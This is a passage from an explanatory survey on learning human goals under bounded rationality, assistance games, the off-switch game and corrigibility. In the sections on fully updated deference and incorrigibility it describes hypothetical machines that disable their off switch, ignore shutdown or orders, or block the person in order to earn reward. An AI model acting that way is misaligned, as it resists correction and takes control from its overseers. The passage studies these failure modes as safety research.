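The improvement is good evidence that the learner found something useful about the players, but not that it found their beliefs. A slower game would also suit somebody who understands gravity perfectly well but can't react in time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar alternative, that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. This difference may not matter for steering a spacecraft, but it does matter for deciding whether to correct a player's beliefs or give her more time.

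The method also assumes that the player's beliefs stay the same while the learner observes her, which is more realistic for a practised player than for a beginner. In the tasks with continuous movement, the model of the player's imagined physics had at most seven adjustable parameters. Reddy and colleagues expect that larger models would need stronger assumptions.

### Plans that stop short

Even a person with correct beliefs may fail because she didn't think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model somebody who plans a little, acts, and then plans again:

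1. She starts with a goal and a search budget, the number of situations she will consider before acting. The model draws the budget at random, usually making it moderate and only rarely very large.
2. She explores possible sequences of actions, concentrating on those that seem to bring her closer to the goal, though with some randomness.
3. When the budget runs out, she carries out the partial plan that leads to the most promising situation she has found.
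4. When that plan ends, or something unexpected happens, she draws a new budget and plans from where she is.

Chan and colleagues simulated short-sighted people who ignored every reward beyond a fixed number of steps. If the only reward is ten steps away, such a person looking three steps ahead has no reason to prefer one move to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' planner would still head roughly in the right direction, because she has an estimate of how far away the goal is.

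Their main test is a puzzle with doors, keys and gems, in which each key opens only one door. In one run, the player uses her first key on a door near the blue gem, without realising that she needs to collect two other keys first. She can no longer reach the gem, but the learner still infers that she wanted it.

An office version shows how assuming a different amount of planning can reverse the inference. A woman has one key, which stays in whatever lock she opens. It fits the lounge door and a cupboard containing two more keys. The balcony is on the far side of the lounge, behind another locked door. To reach the balcony, she should open the cupboard first. Instead she opens the lounge, walks to the balcony door and finds it locked.

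Suppose a person is equally likely, beforehand, to want the lounge or the balcony. A full-planning learner assumes she works out the whole route and rarely makes mistakes, while a short-planning learner assumes that people who want the balcony often look only one door ahead.

| | Full-planning learner | Short-planning learner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she opens the lounge if she wants the lounge | 98% | 98% |
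| Chance she opens the lounge if she wants the balcony | 2% | 60% |
| Chance she then walks to the balcony door if she wants the lounge | 10% | 10% |
| Chance she then walks to the balcony door if she wants the balcony | 10% | 90% |
| Resulting probability that she wants the balcony | 2% | 85% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. The short-planning learner assigns the woman's behaviour a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 if she wants the balcony and 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 if she wants the lounge, so the probability that she wants the balcony is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.098), or about 0.85. The full-planning learner gets no information from her walk to the balcony door, because a woman who had worked everything out would already know that she couldn't open it. The full-planning learner would therefore leave her in the lounge, while the short-planning learner would fetch another key.

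The learner infers a person's goal while she is still acting by keeping a set of guesses about her goal and current plan. It extends each guess only as far as her latest action and discards those that no longer fit, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every possible goal in advance, which Bayesian IRL normally requires.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their learner with two versions of Bayesian IRL that assumed Boltzmann rationality. One explored each problem without help, and the other received the paths it would later observe, which is impossible in practice but made its calculations much easier. The table gives the share of cases in which each learner ranked the right goal first after seeing three quarters of a path.

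| Task (number of possible goals) | Limited planning | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi (3) | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The unaided Boltzmann learner did badly in the three larger tasks largely because it couldn't finish its calculations. When it was given the paths in advance, it picked the right goal more often than the limited-planning learner in all four tasks. So these figures mainly show that modelling limited planning takes less computation. In the gem puzzle, the limited-planning learner took about 3 seconds to start, and the unaided Boltzmann learner took 55 minutes. The limited-planning learner also gave the right goal a higher probability. In the word task, this was typically 90 per cent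 at this stage, against 45 per cent for the Boltzmann learner with paths in advance.

A pilot study provides stronger evidence for the psychology. Eight people guessed the player's goal in ten runs of the gem puzzle, six of which were inefficient or unsuccessful. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the limited-planning learner's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann learner's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one run, the player turned back for a key she had missed. People's guesses and the limited-planning learner's then shifted toward a different goal, but the Boltzmann learner's barely changed, because its formula makes undoing an earlier move fairly probable.

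Most of the inefficient paths in the accuracy tests came from the same kind of planner that the learner assumed. When five people supplied the paths, the learner ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem puzzle and 73 per cent in the word task. It did worse when simulated players judged distance to the goal very differently from the way it assumed, and its accuracy fell to 43 per cent in one version of the word task. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review, which summarises the referees' opinions, raised a related concern that the method assumes knowledge of the person's planning strategy. It also noted that actions in the model never have random effects.

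### Predicting behaviour and finding goals

Researchers can train a model on records of what people do instead of choosing a bias or a planning limit. The choices13k dataset, for example, contains people's choices in more than 13,000 problems about gambles. Peterson and colleagues showed in 2021 that simple machine learning models could capture these choices, as Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. Binz and Schulz later trained a language model on the same data and achieved similar performance.

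Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) keep the Boltzmann formula but apply it to a person's entire policy instead of to each separate action. This lets the model represent habits, because somebody who follows one policy will tend to act the same way whenever the same situation returns.

Accurate prediction is enough for some purposes. A coffee robot that correctly predicts whether a colleague will step aside can avoid a collision, whatever his reasons. But predicting what someone will do doesn't show what he wants. For example, we could correctly predict when the video watcher will go to bed without learning whether he values sleep.

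A model can also predict people's choices about gambles without distinguishing their preferences from their mistakes. Suppose it correctly predicts that most people will take 5 dollars for certain instead of an even chance of winning 12 dollars, although the gamble is worth 6 dollars on average. They may dislike risk, in which case a machine that chooses for them should take the 5 dollars. Or they may have misjudged the gamble, in which case they might thank the machine for choosing it.

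Trained models can still help infer people's goals if their training includes situations where those goals are known. Shah and colleagues' first method and Reddy and colleagues' method both work this way. A model trained on gambles could be used in the same way if its designer assumed that the participants wanted as much money as possible. The designer would also have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they choose a career or a bedtime.

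### How rational language models take people to be

Language models learn from a huge amount of writing about people, so they might already contain a good model of people. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Newer systems have since replaced all of them, so the results describe that generation.

In the first experiment, the models predicted people's choices in 9,831 of the gambling problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the highest average payoff. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the real choices, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 0.64. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to the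 human choices than its predictions for people were.

The more capable models generally came closer to the rule when they reasoned step by step. Without it, they didn't closely match either the rule or people's behavior, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on edited text, from which writers have removed many mistakes, may lead models to treat people as less error-prone than they are.

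In this experiment, "rational" means following the rule that maximises average money, not expected utility. Part of the gap between people's choices and the rule may therefore reflect a reasonable dislike of risk rather than mistakes, but the models were still wrong about what people would do.

The second experiment reversed the task, giving the models other people's choices and asking what those people liked. Somebody who takes one red sweet and gives up both a blue and a green one probably likes red more than somebody who takes a red sweet when there is nothing else to choose. The models compared 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's ranking at 0.97, and at 0.87 in a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets.

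This agreement doesn't show that the inferences were right. People's rankings of the sweets were almost identical to those of a model that assumes noisily rational choosers, and other psychological studies have also found that people overestimate how rational others are. So a language model can seem to understand people because its inferences contain the same mistake that people make about one another. For the same reason, agreement with human judges is a weaker test of the bias-specific and limited-planning models, although the observers of Alice's lunch did readily think of temptation and false beliefs.

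Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models, in different versions and sizes, with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. The larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. Telling a model to decide rationally reduced its biases.

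These results complicate the pattern from 2024, when models choosing between gambles on a person's behalf became very rational once they reasoned step by step. But Bini and colleagues tested language models' own answers, not their predictions of what people would do. A model could answer with human-like biases and still overestimate how rational its user is, or answer rationally and correctly predict the user's mistakes. To find out whether today's models predict people's behavior more accurately, researchers would need to compare the models' predictions with people's recorded choices, as Liu and colleagues did.

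## Assistance games, in which only the person knows the objective

Better models of people help a machine interpret behaviour, but most of them describe a person who acts as if no machine were observing her. In an assistance game, the person and the machine both act to maximise her reward function, which only she knows. She therefore has an incentive to show the machine what she wants, and it has an incentive to learn this.

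### Three principles and a formal definition

Russell bases this approach on three principles from *Human Compatible*, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

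The second principle drops the assumption that the machine knows the objective. The third still requires a model of the person, so the machine can make any mistake that a wrong model would cause.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already given the idea a mathematical form. Their game adds a second player and a hidden parameter, θ, to a Markov decision process. It consists of:

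- a set of world states;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine;
- transition probabilities, which depend on what both of them do;
- a set of possible values of θ, each of which picks out one reward function;
- starting probabilities for the world state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor.

The game starts with a random world state and a random value of θ. The person sees θ, but the machine doesn't. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action and then see the other's action. They receive the same reward, but only the person can see how large it is. For the coffee robot, θ could be the penalty the office worker assigns to a spill.

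Alan Fern and colleagues had studied the special case where θ specifies a goal state. In this problem, called the hidden-goal MDP, an assistant helps a person reach a goal that the assistant cannot see. Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, so she has no reason in their model to teach the assistant anything.

Ordinary IRL infers what a person wants but doesn't cover how to help her get it. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches somebody wash her face and get a coffee. If the robot infers her reward function and adopts it as its own, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A robot that plays an assistance game should make her coffee while she is washing.

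### Turning two players into one planner

Finding the best pair of policies for two players who have different information is usually very hard, and general algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that assistance games are easier, because the objective's parameters, θ, are the only thing the person knows that the machine doesn't.

Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step:

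1. The coordinator tells the machine which action to take, and gives the person a rule that lists one action for each possible θ.
2. The person looks up her own θ and takes the action listed.
3. The coordinator sees her action, works out which values of θ it makes more likely, and issues the next instructions.

This leaves a single planner with hidden information, which is an ordinary POMDP. It has one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a possible value of θ. If the coffee robot has 20 world states and the worker has one of three possible spill penalties, there are 60 hidden states. The number of choices for the coordinator grows faster. If each player has four actions, there are 4³ = 64 rules for the person and four actions for the machine, or 256 combinations at every step. Later algorithms deal with part of this difficulty.

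The reduction also implies that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ, so the machine doesn't need to remember how it came to that belief. But the result assumes the person and the machine agreed on a plan beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a person can't be programmed to follow her part of it.

### Why the person should teach

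A person who simply does a task well may be a poor teacher. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She first makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly more:

| What she makes | Value of her items | What the machine then makes | Value of its items | Total |
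|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gains 4.1 on the machine's turn by giving up 0.02 on her own. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). An expert who ignored the machine would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to inform the machine.

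They then compared performing with teaching in a simulation. A person steers a robot round a grid, and the robot infers her reward function with maximum-entropy IRL. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. One simulated person collected as much reward as she could during the demonstration. The other chose the path with the highest value of

reward of the path − η × (distance between features)².

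The distance is between the features of her path and the average features the robot would expect from someone with her goals. The constant η sets how much reward she will give up to be informative.

In an example with two good areas, the performer went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, while the teacher visited both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested 500 random reward functions with three features and 500 with ten. The robot lost less reward after watching the teacher than after watching the performer, and its estimate of the reward function was closer to the truth by two other measures. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that would lead to the same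 path.

The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, so the experiment measures how much a well-informed teacher can gain. Real users would first have to work out what the robot infers from their behaviour.

### When the machine wrongly expects a lesson

When people may be teaching, a machine could learn more by treating their behaviour as a lesson, but this can mislead it if they aren't teaching. Suppose a woman values time in the garden at 10 and time in the kitchen at 8, and she spends a whole demonstration in the garden. A machine that takes her behaviour literally infers only that the kitchen is worth no more than 10 to her, and may estimate its value at 5. A machine that treats her behaviour as a lesson infers that she would have shown it the kitchen if the kitchen were any good, and may estimate its value at 1. If the garden later closes and the choice is between the kitchen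 and a library worth 4, the first machine takes her to the kitchen, while the second takes her to the library, which is worth half as much to her.

Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved in 2019 that the literal reading is the more robust one in any game where the two players share a payoff. The argument needs only two comparisons:

1. The literal machine does the best it can with a person who simply performs. So a performer does at least as well with a literal machine as with one that expects a lesson.
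2. A teacher picks the behaviour that works best with a literal machine. So a literal machine does at least as well with a teacher as with a performer.

It follows that a machine that takes a person's actions literally when the person is actually teaching does at least as well as a machine that expects teaching when the person is just doing the task. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data also supported taking people's actions literally.

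A person teaching a machine could even use a code. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of a person whose moves in a practice maze carried no penalty. She could use left and right as binary digits to spell out her whole reward function, which would give the machine far more information than an ordinary demonstration. But if the machine decoded the moves slightly wrongly, it might behave arbitrarily badly. An ordinary demonstration is safer because people usually do things that resemble what they want.

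### When uncertainty about the goal can be averaged away

Averaging over an uncertain objective is harmless if the machine can't learn any more about θ, because each policy's expected value is then just its average value over the possible reward functions.

For example, suppose that by the last step of the paperclip game, the machine has concluded that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely. The average is 1/6, which makes 90 staples worth 75, 50 of each item worth 50, and 90 paperclips worth 15. The person will give no more evidence, so the machine can make 90 staples as if it knew that θ was 1/6.

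Before the last step, averaging can be a mistake. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Its average value is 2, which is better than the 0 from doing nothing, so a machine that looks only at the average will act. A machine that keeps the two possibilities separate can ask her first:

- act on the average: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- ask, then act only if the action is good: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

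The difference of 4 is the value of her answer. If the machine has already replaced the two possibilities with their average, it has no reason to ask her.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this reasoning to a machine that can disable its own off switch. The machine moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the person; it can switch itself off; or it can defer, which means telling her its plan and letting her either allow it or switch the machine off. With the numbers above and a person who never errs, the three choices compare as follows:

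| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring beats the next best choice by the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (here 6) and the expected loss that the person prevents in the bad cases (here 4).

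Waiting is better than acting at once only if the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning switched the machine off at random half the time, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth half of 2, which is less than acting at once. A machine that models the person as part of its surroundings treats the off switch as the same kind of random interruption.

The result also depends on how often she makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

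0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. More generally, let the action be worth +v with probability p and −v otherwise. Deferring is worth v(p − e) and acting is worth v(2p − 1), so deferring is better than acting when e < 1 − p. This means the person's chance of erring must be lower than the machine's estimate of the chance that its plan is bad. If p is below one half, the machine would otherwise switch itself off, and deferring is better when e < p.

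Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can choose the right action on its own, and the toddler would have no idea when to press a red button to stop it.

They also analysed people who follow the Boltzmann formula and so err mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

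σ²s − |μ|c,

where s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random. Deferring pays when the machine is uncertain enough, and she is discerning enough, for the first term to be larger.

Making the machine as uncertain as possible, so that it always defers, would lead it to propose worse plans, because it would choose them with less information than it could have. In simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the machine had more actions to choose from.

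Russell claims further advantages for assistance games. Under certain assumptions about the machine's initial beliefs, the person is never worse off with the machine than without it. The machine will also tend to leave alone anything whose value it doesn't know. Even if it knows nothing about her preferences, it can help by giving her more options. Critics doubt that the assumptions about its beliefs will hold.

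### Deference that fades with confidence

As the machine learns, p moves towards 0 or 1 and it tolerates fewer mistakes. When it is 90 per cent sure that its plan is good, it defers only to a person who errs less than 10 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, the limit is 1 per cent. The limit falls more slowly when a bad plan would do more harm than a good one would do good. If a bad plan would lose 100 and a good one would gain 10, a machine that is 99 per cent sure will still defer to somebody who errs up to about 9 per cent of the time. Once it is certain, it will not defer to anyone who might err.

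Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and adds that a clever machine need not wait until it is certain. Suppose the person errs 5 per cent of the time, so that deferring is worth 5.5. If the machine could find out by other means whether the action is good, with a loss of 0.2 for investigating, then keeping control and investigating would be worth 5.8. The machine would do better to disable the switch, learn what it can about her, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation of their own model, in which the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information.

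Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with a machine that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer reaches for the off switch, which tells the machine that blue paperclips are probably wrong. Letting her switch it off is attractive, because people would then pursue what they really want. But by its own standards the machine does better to resist, find out which theory fits best, and fill the world with red paperclips. None of the three theories is close to what people want, so further learning doesn't bring the machine any closer.

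If one of the machine's theories is true and the machine learns correctly, losing the off switch may do little harm. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a machine wouldn't need an off switch if it had set up its inference correctly and had really removed its uncertainty. He added that the machine might remain uncertain if people's preferences can change. But people want an off switch mainly in case the inference is wrong, and a machine with wrong theories can become just as confident as one with the right ones.

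In replies published in Astral Codex Ten, Russell maintains that the machine would let people switch it off, because it starts with weak beliefs and narrows them only gradually. He also rejects the complaint that assistance games just replace the problem of specifying human values with that of specifying how to learn them. His analogy is that a programmer can write a method for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, and prove that it works, without being able to guess the answer.

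Yudkowsky agrees that a correct rule for learning human values would be far simpler than a list of those values. But he says nobody knows such a rule, and that a machine with a wrong one would get the information it needed from people and then go ahead without them. He also doubts that anybody knows how to give a goal of this kind to a system trained by deep learning. Russell answers that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly.

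The analogy with square roots partly supports Russell, since finding a method is progress even before anybody has the answer. It also gives Yudkowsky some support, because a programmer can check a square root by squaring it, but nobody has a comparable check for a learned theory of what people want.

### A machine that is sure of the wrong thing

A machine can also be too certain about the objective from the start. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

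Suppose the programmer forgot to include broken vases in any of the reward functions that the coffee robot considers. All of them rate a short cut past a vase at +10, so p is 1, and the robot will ignore anybody who might make a mistake. If the office worker presses the switch, the robot can only conclude that she slipped. Evidence can't correct this, because the right reward function was left out and so has a probability of zero. Ordinary errors in the starting probabilities matter less. If the robot gives the right reward function half the probability it deserves, evidence will correct the error.

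Carey argues that researchers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, their obedience might depend on one small module that engineers have verified, instead of on an entire set of beliefs and reward functions.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same weakness in *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, and Hadfield-Menell described the results to Filan. In each round, a simulated person sees ten possible actions and orders the robot to take one. The robot learns from her orders but may do something else. If the robot knew which features of an action mattered to her, it did better by weighing up each order than by always obeying, because it could avoid some of her mistakes. Considering extra, irrelevant features did little harm, because the robot eventually learned to ignore them.

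When enough features were missing from the robot's model, it could disobey even the first order and never recover. For example, the office worker might tell the coffee robot to take the back corridor because the paint in the hallway is wet. If the robot knows only about delays and spills, and the hallway is both quicker and safer for the coffee that day, no reward function it considers can explain the order, so it will treat the order as a mistake and drive through the wet paint.

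Hadfield-Menell concludes that a machine should weigh up orders when its designers have a good list of what matters, but simply obey for a long initial period when they are less sure. He thinks self-driving cars roughly fit the first case, partly because a passenger who has to take over suddenly may drive worse than the car. A machine that allows for features it doesn't yet know about will tend to obey for a long time anyway, because it needs more evidence to narrow down a larger set of reward functions.

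Filan pointed out a limit to that reply. When a person gives an order that makes no sense to the machine, she may be wrong, or she may care about something that the machine can't observe. Hadfield-Menell agreed that her behaviour sometimes can't show which is true. This is the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, and the designer has to settle it with an assumption.

Designers also have to estimate how reliable people are, and whether it is safer to guess high or low depends on how probable it is, on the machine's estimate, that its plan is good. In the example with p = 0.6, suppose the person errs 5 per cent of the time but the machine's estimate is 45 per cent. The machine acts and gets 2 instead of the 5.5 it would get by deferring. If she errs 45 per cent of the time and the estimate is 5 per cent, the machine defers and gets 1.5 instead of 2. Overestimating her reliability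 therefore loses much less than underestimating it in this example. But if p is 0.99, a machine that defers to somebody who errs 45 per cent of the time gets 5.4 instead of 9.8, so overestimating her reliability can also lead to a large loss.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is an advantage or a flaw that the machine treats shutdown only as evidence, citing Milli's work on one side and Carey's on the other. One alternative is indifference, in which designers adjust the rewards so that the machine gains nothing by preventing a shutdown. But indifference gives the machine no reason to keep the switch working.

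Some critics want the machine to doubt more than its estimate of the person's objective. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a machine that accepts that its whole formula for learning from people might be wrong, and doesn't treat this as just one more uncertainty to average over. It would let its programmers watch and correct it instead of drawing every conclusion from the formula and then ignoring the programmers. Nobody has turned this description into an accepted mathematical model.

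*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make a machine meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in all problems where it can shut down, tamper with its own rewards or cause a catastrophe. The paper proposes using several separate rewards in a strict order, so that the machine uses the reward for its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out dangerous actions. This keeps the machine's estimate of its plan's value from overriding the off switch, but designers then have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

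### People who err or cannot compare the options

The original off-switch game simply gives the machine a belief about the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the game more formal by drawing the value at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also models how the machine forms its belief from the person's choices.

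In one example, a cook compares pairs of risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the machine estimates how much she would like every possible amount and how uncertain each estimate is. It then compares a new recipe with her usual one. It can make the new one at once, do nothing, or let her decide. Her choices contain random errors, mostly between recipes she likes about equally.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that the earlier results still hold. If the cook never errs and the machine is uncertain, deferring is always optimal. If she sometimes errs, the machine defers only if it is uncertain enough. They also show that once each message burdens the cook even slightly, a machine that is certain never defers, even to a cook who never errs, because her answer can't improve its decision. They conclude that people who want a working off switch shouldn't penalise a machine for asking.

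In 1,000 simulations, the machine received 30 comparisons with errors in them and estimated the cook's tastes in four ways. One method kept only the best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. The other three kept track of uncertainty, and all of them sometimes deferred. The first result follows from the theory, since a machine with only one estimate acts as if it were certain. The similarity of the other three suggests that even a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none, which is more useful to engineers.

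Benavoli and colleagues then drop the assumption that the cook can rank every pair of recipes. In one version, she can't tell two recipes apart if their values differ by less than some threshold, say 0.5. Suppose the new recipe is worth 6 to her and the usual one 5.8. If the machine defers, she accepts either, and the model subtracts a small penalty, say 0.1, because her answer was imprecise. Deferring is then worth 5.9 or 5.7, both less than 6, so a machine that knows her tastes exactly will make the new recipe without asking.

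If the machine is uncertain, whether it defers depends on how it compares two possible values with a single number. A cautious rule uses the lower value and makes the machine defer less often than a generous rule, which uses the higher value.

In another version, the cook has several utility functions that may conflict, like the woman who could rank neither law nor music teaching above the other. If she makes no errors, deferring is never worse than the alternatives by all of her standards at once. But it may not be better by all of them either, and the model doesn't settle what the machine should do when no option is. Benavoli and colleagues expect the machine to defer more often in this version, because several utility functions are harder to learn than one. Their model has only one round and assumes that both players know the machine's starting beliefs, which Benavoli and colleagues consider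 unlikely in practice.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The basic assistance game also assumes that the person knows θ from the start. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this seems doubtful, and pointed to *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which drops the assumption. In a multi-armed bandit problem, somebody repeatedly chooses between options and learns how good they are only by trying them. In Chan and colleagues' version, a machine helps with the choices, and it sees which options the person picks but not how much she enjoys them.

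Suppose a visitor has never tried tea or coffee. She would enjoy 80 per cent of the coffees from the office machine and 50 per cent of the teas. If she tries each once, there is a one in ten chance that she will dislike the coffee and enjoy the tea, and she may then drink tea from then on. A robot that assumes she knows her own tastes will conclude that she prefers tea and will bring it to her every day.

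A person who chooses in a simpler way may be easier to help. Suppose she repeats her last order if she enjoyed it and switches drinks if she didn't. On her own, she will enjoy about 71 per cent of her drinks, because she switches away from coffee after every bad cup. But a robot that knows her habit can tell from each order whether she enjoyed the previous drink. After enough orders, it will work out that coffee suits her better and bring it every time, so she will enjoy 80 per cent of her drinks.

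Chan and colleagues found that people who choose better on their own don't necessarily do better with a machine's help, because their choices may reveal less about what they have experienced. The machine can also help at first, when neither it nor the person knows what she likes, because it may be better at working out what she should try next. In the office, the robot could bring the new tea drinker a few more coffees before it settles on tea.

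## Assistance games at scale and in language-model assistants

The assistance games about paperclips, risotto and hot drinks are small, with a few decisions and usually only a few possible goals. An assistant that helps somebody build a house or write a program faces far more possibilities. For years, most researchers regarded assistance games of that size as too hard to solve.

### Two sources of difficulty

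Assistance games are hard to scale partly because the machine has to plan over its own beliefs about the person's goal. With two possible goals, its belief is a single number, but with a thousand it is a list of probabilities, and the machine must work out how each of its actions and each possible reply from the person would change the whole list.

The other difficulty is that an action has no fixed meaning. Suppose the office worker puts a mug beside the coffee robot. If she would do this only when she wants coffee, the robot can infer that she wants coffee, but if she would also do it when she wants tea, the robot cannot tell from the mug which she wants. To interpret the mug, the robot has to know what she would have done under every other goal, and that may depend on how she expects the robot to respond. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call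 this dependence on the person's entire policy a distinctive feature of assistance games.

Practical work usually avoids the circularity by choosing a human model in advance and keeping it fixed. The machine then faces an ordinary POMDP in which the person's goal is the hidden part of the state. However well it solves this problem, it will be useful only to people who behave roughly like the model.

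### A house whose plan the assistant cannot see

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried this approach in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each position holds air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the person sees the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each incorrect one. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

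PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task. When it was used to train an assistant alongside a simulated person, the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues blame the noise in the reward. If the assistant is 60 per cent sure that a block is correct, placing it earns 0.2 points on average but loses a point four times in ten. The shared reward also rises and falls with the person's moves. Early in training, the clearest pattern in this noisy reward is that placing blocks tends to lose points.

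Rewarding the assistant only for its own moves helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could then earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level:

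1. A neural network reads the history of the game so far. It suggests moves, estimates how many points are still to come, predicts which block belongs at each position, and predicts the person's next move.
2. A tree search tries out sequences of moves in simulation. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and the score. AssistanceZero uses the predicted blocks to estimate the score and the predicted human moves to estimate what happens next.
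3. The assistant plays many games this way with a simulated person.
4. Training then moves the suggested moves towards those the search preferred, the estimated points towards the points earned, and the two predictions towards the real plan and the simulated person's real moves.
5. The assistant plays again with the improved network, and the cycle repeats.

On houses it had not seen in training, the assistant built 27 per cent of the structure. The pair finished more of the house than the simulated person did alone, and she made 158 placements and removals instead of 200. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network itself had learned to help.

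### Which model of the person worked

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of human behavior. Two choose actions to earn reward, and one of these approximates Boltzmann rationality. Others imitate recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions. The rest combine imitation with tree search, so the simulated person looks for rewarding moves but stays close to what people tend to do.

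| Human model | Error in predicting real people's moves | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, with tree search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with tree search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-seeking models built far too fast and predicted people's moves badly. Pure imitation predicted moves best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. Models that combined the two approaches came close to people on both measures and generally produced the most helpful assistants. These results are direct evidence against Boltzmann rationality as a complete account of how people act in this game, though the combined model still assumes that people are trying to earn the reward.

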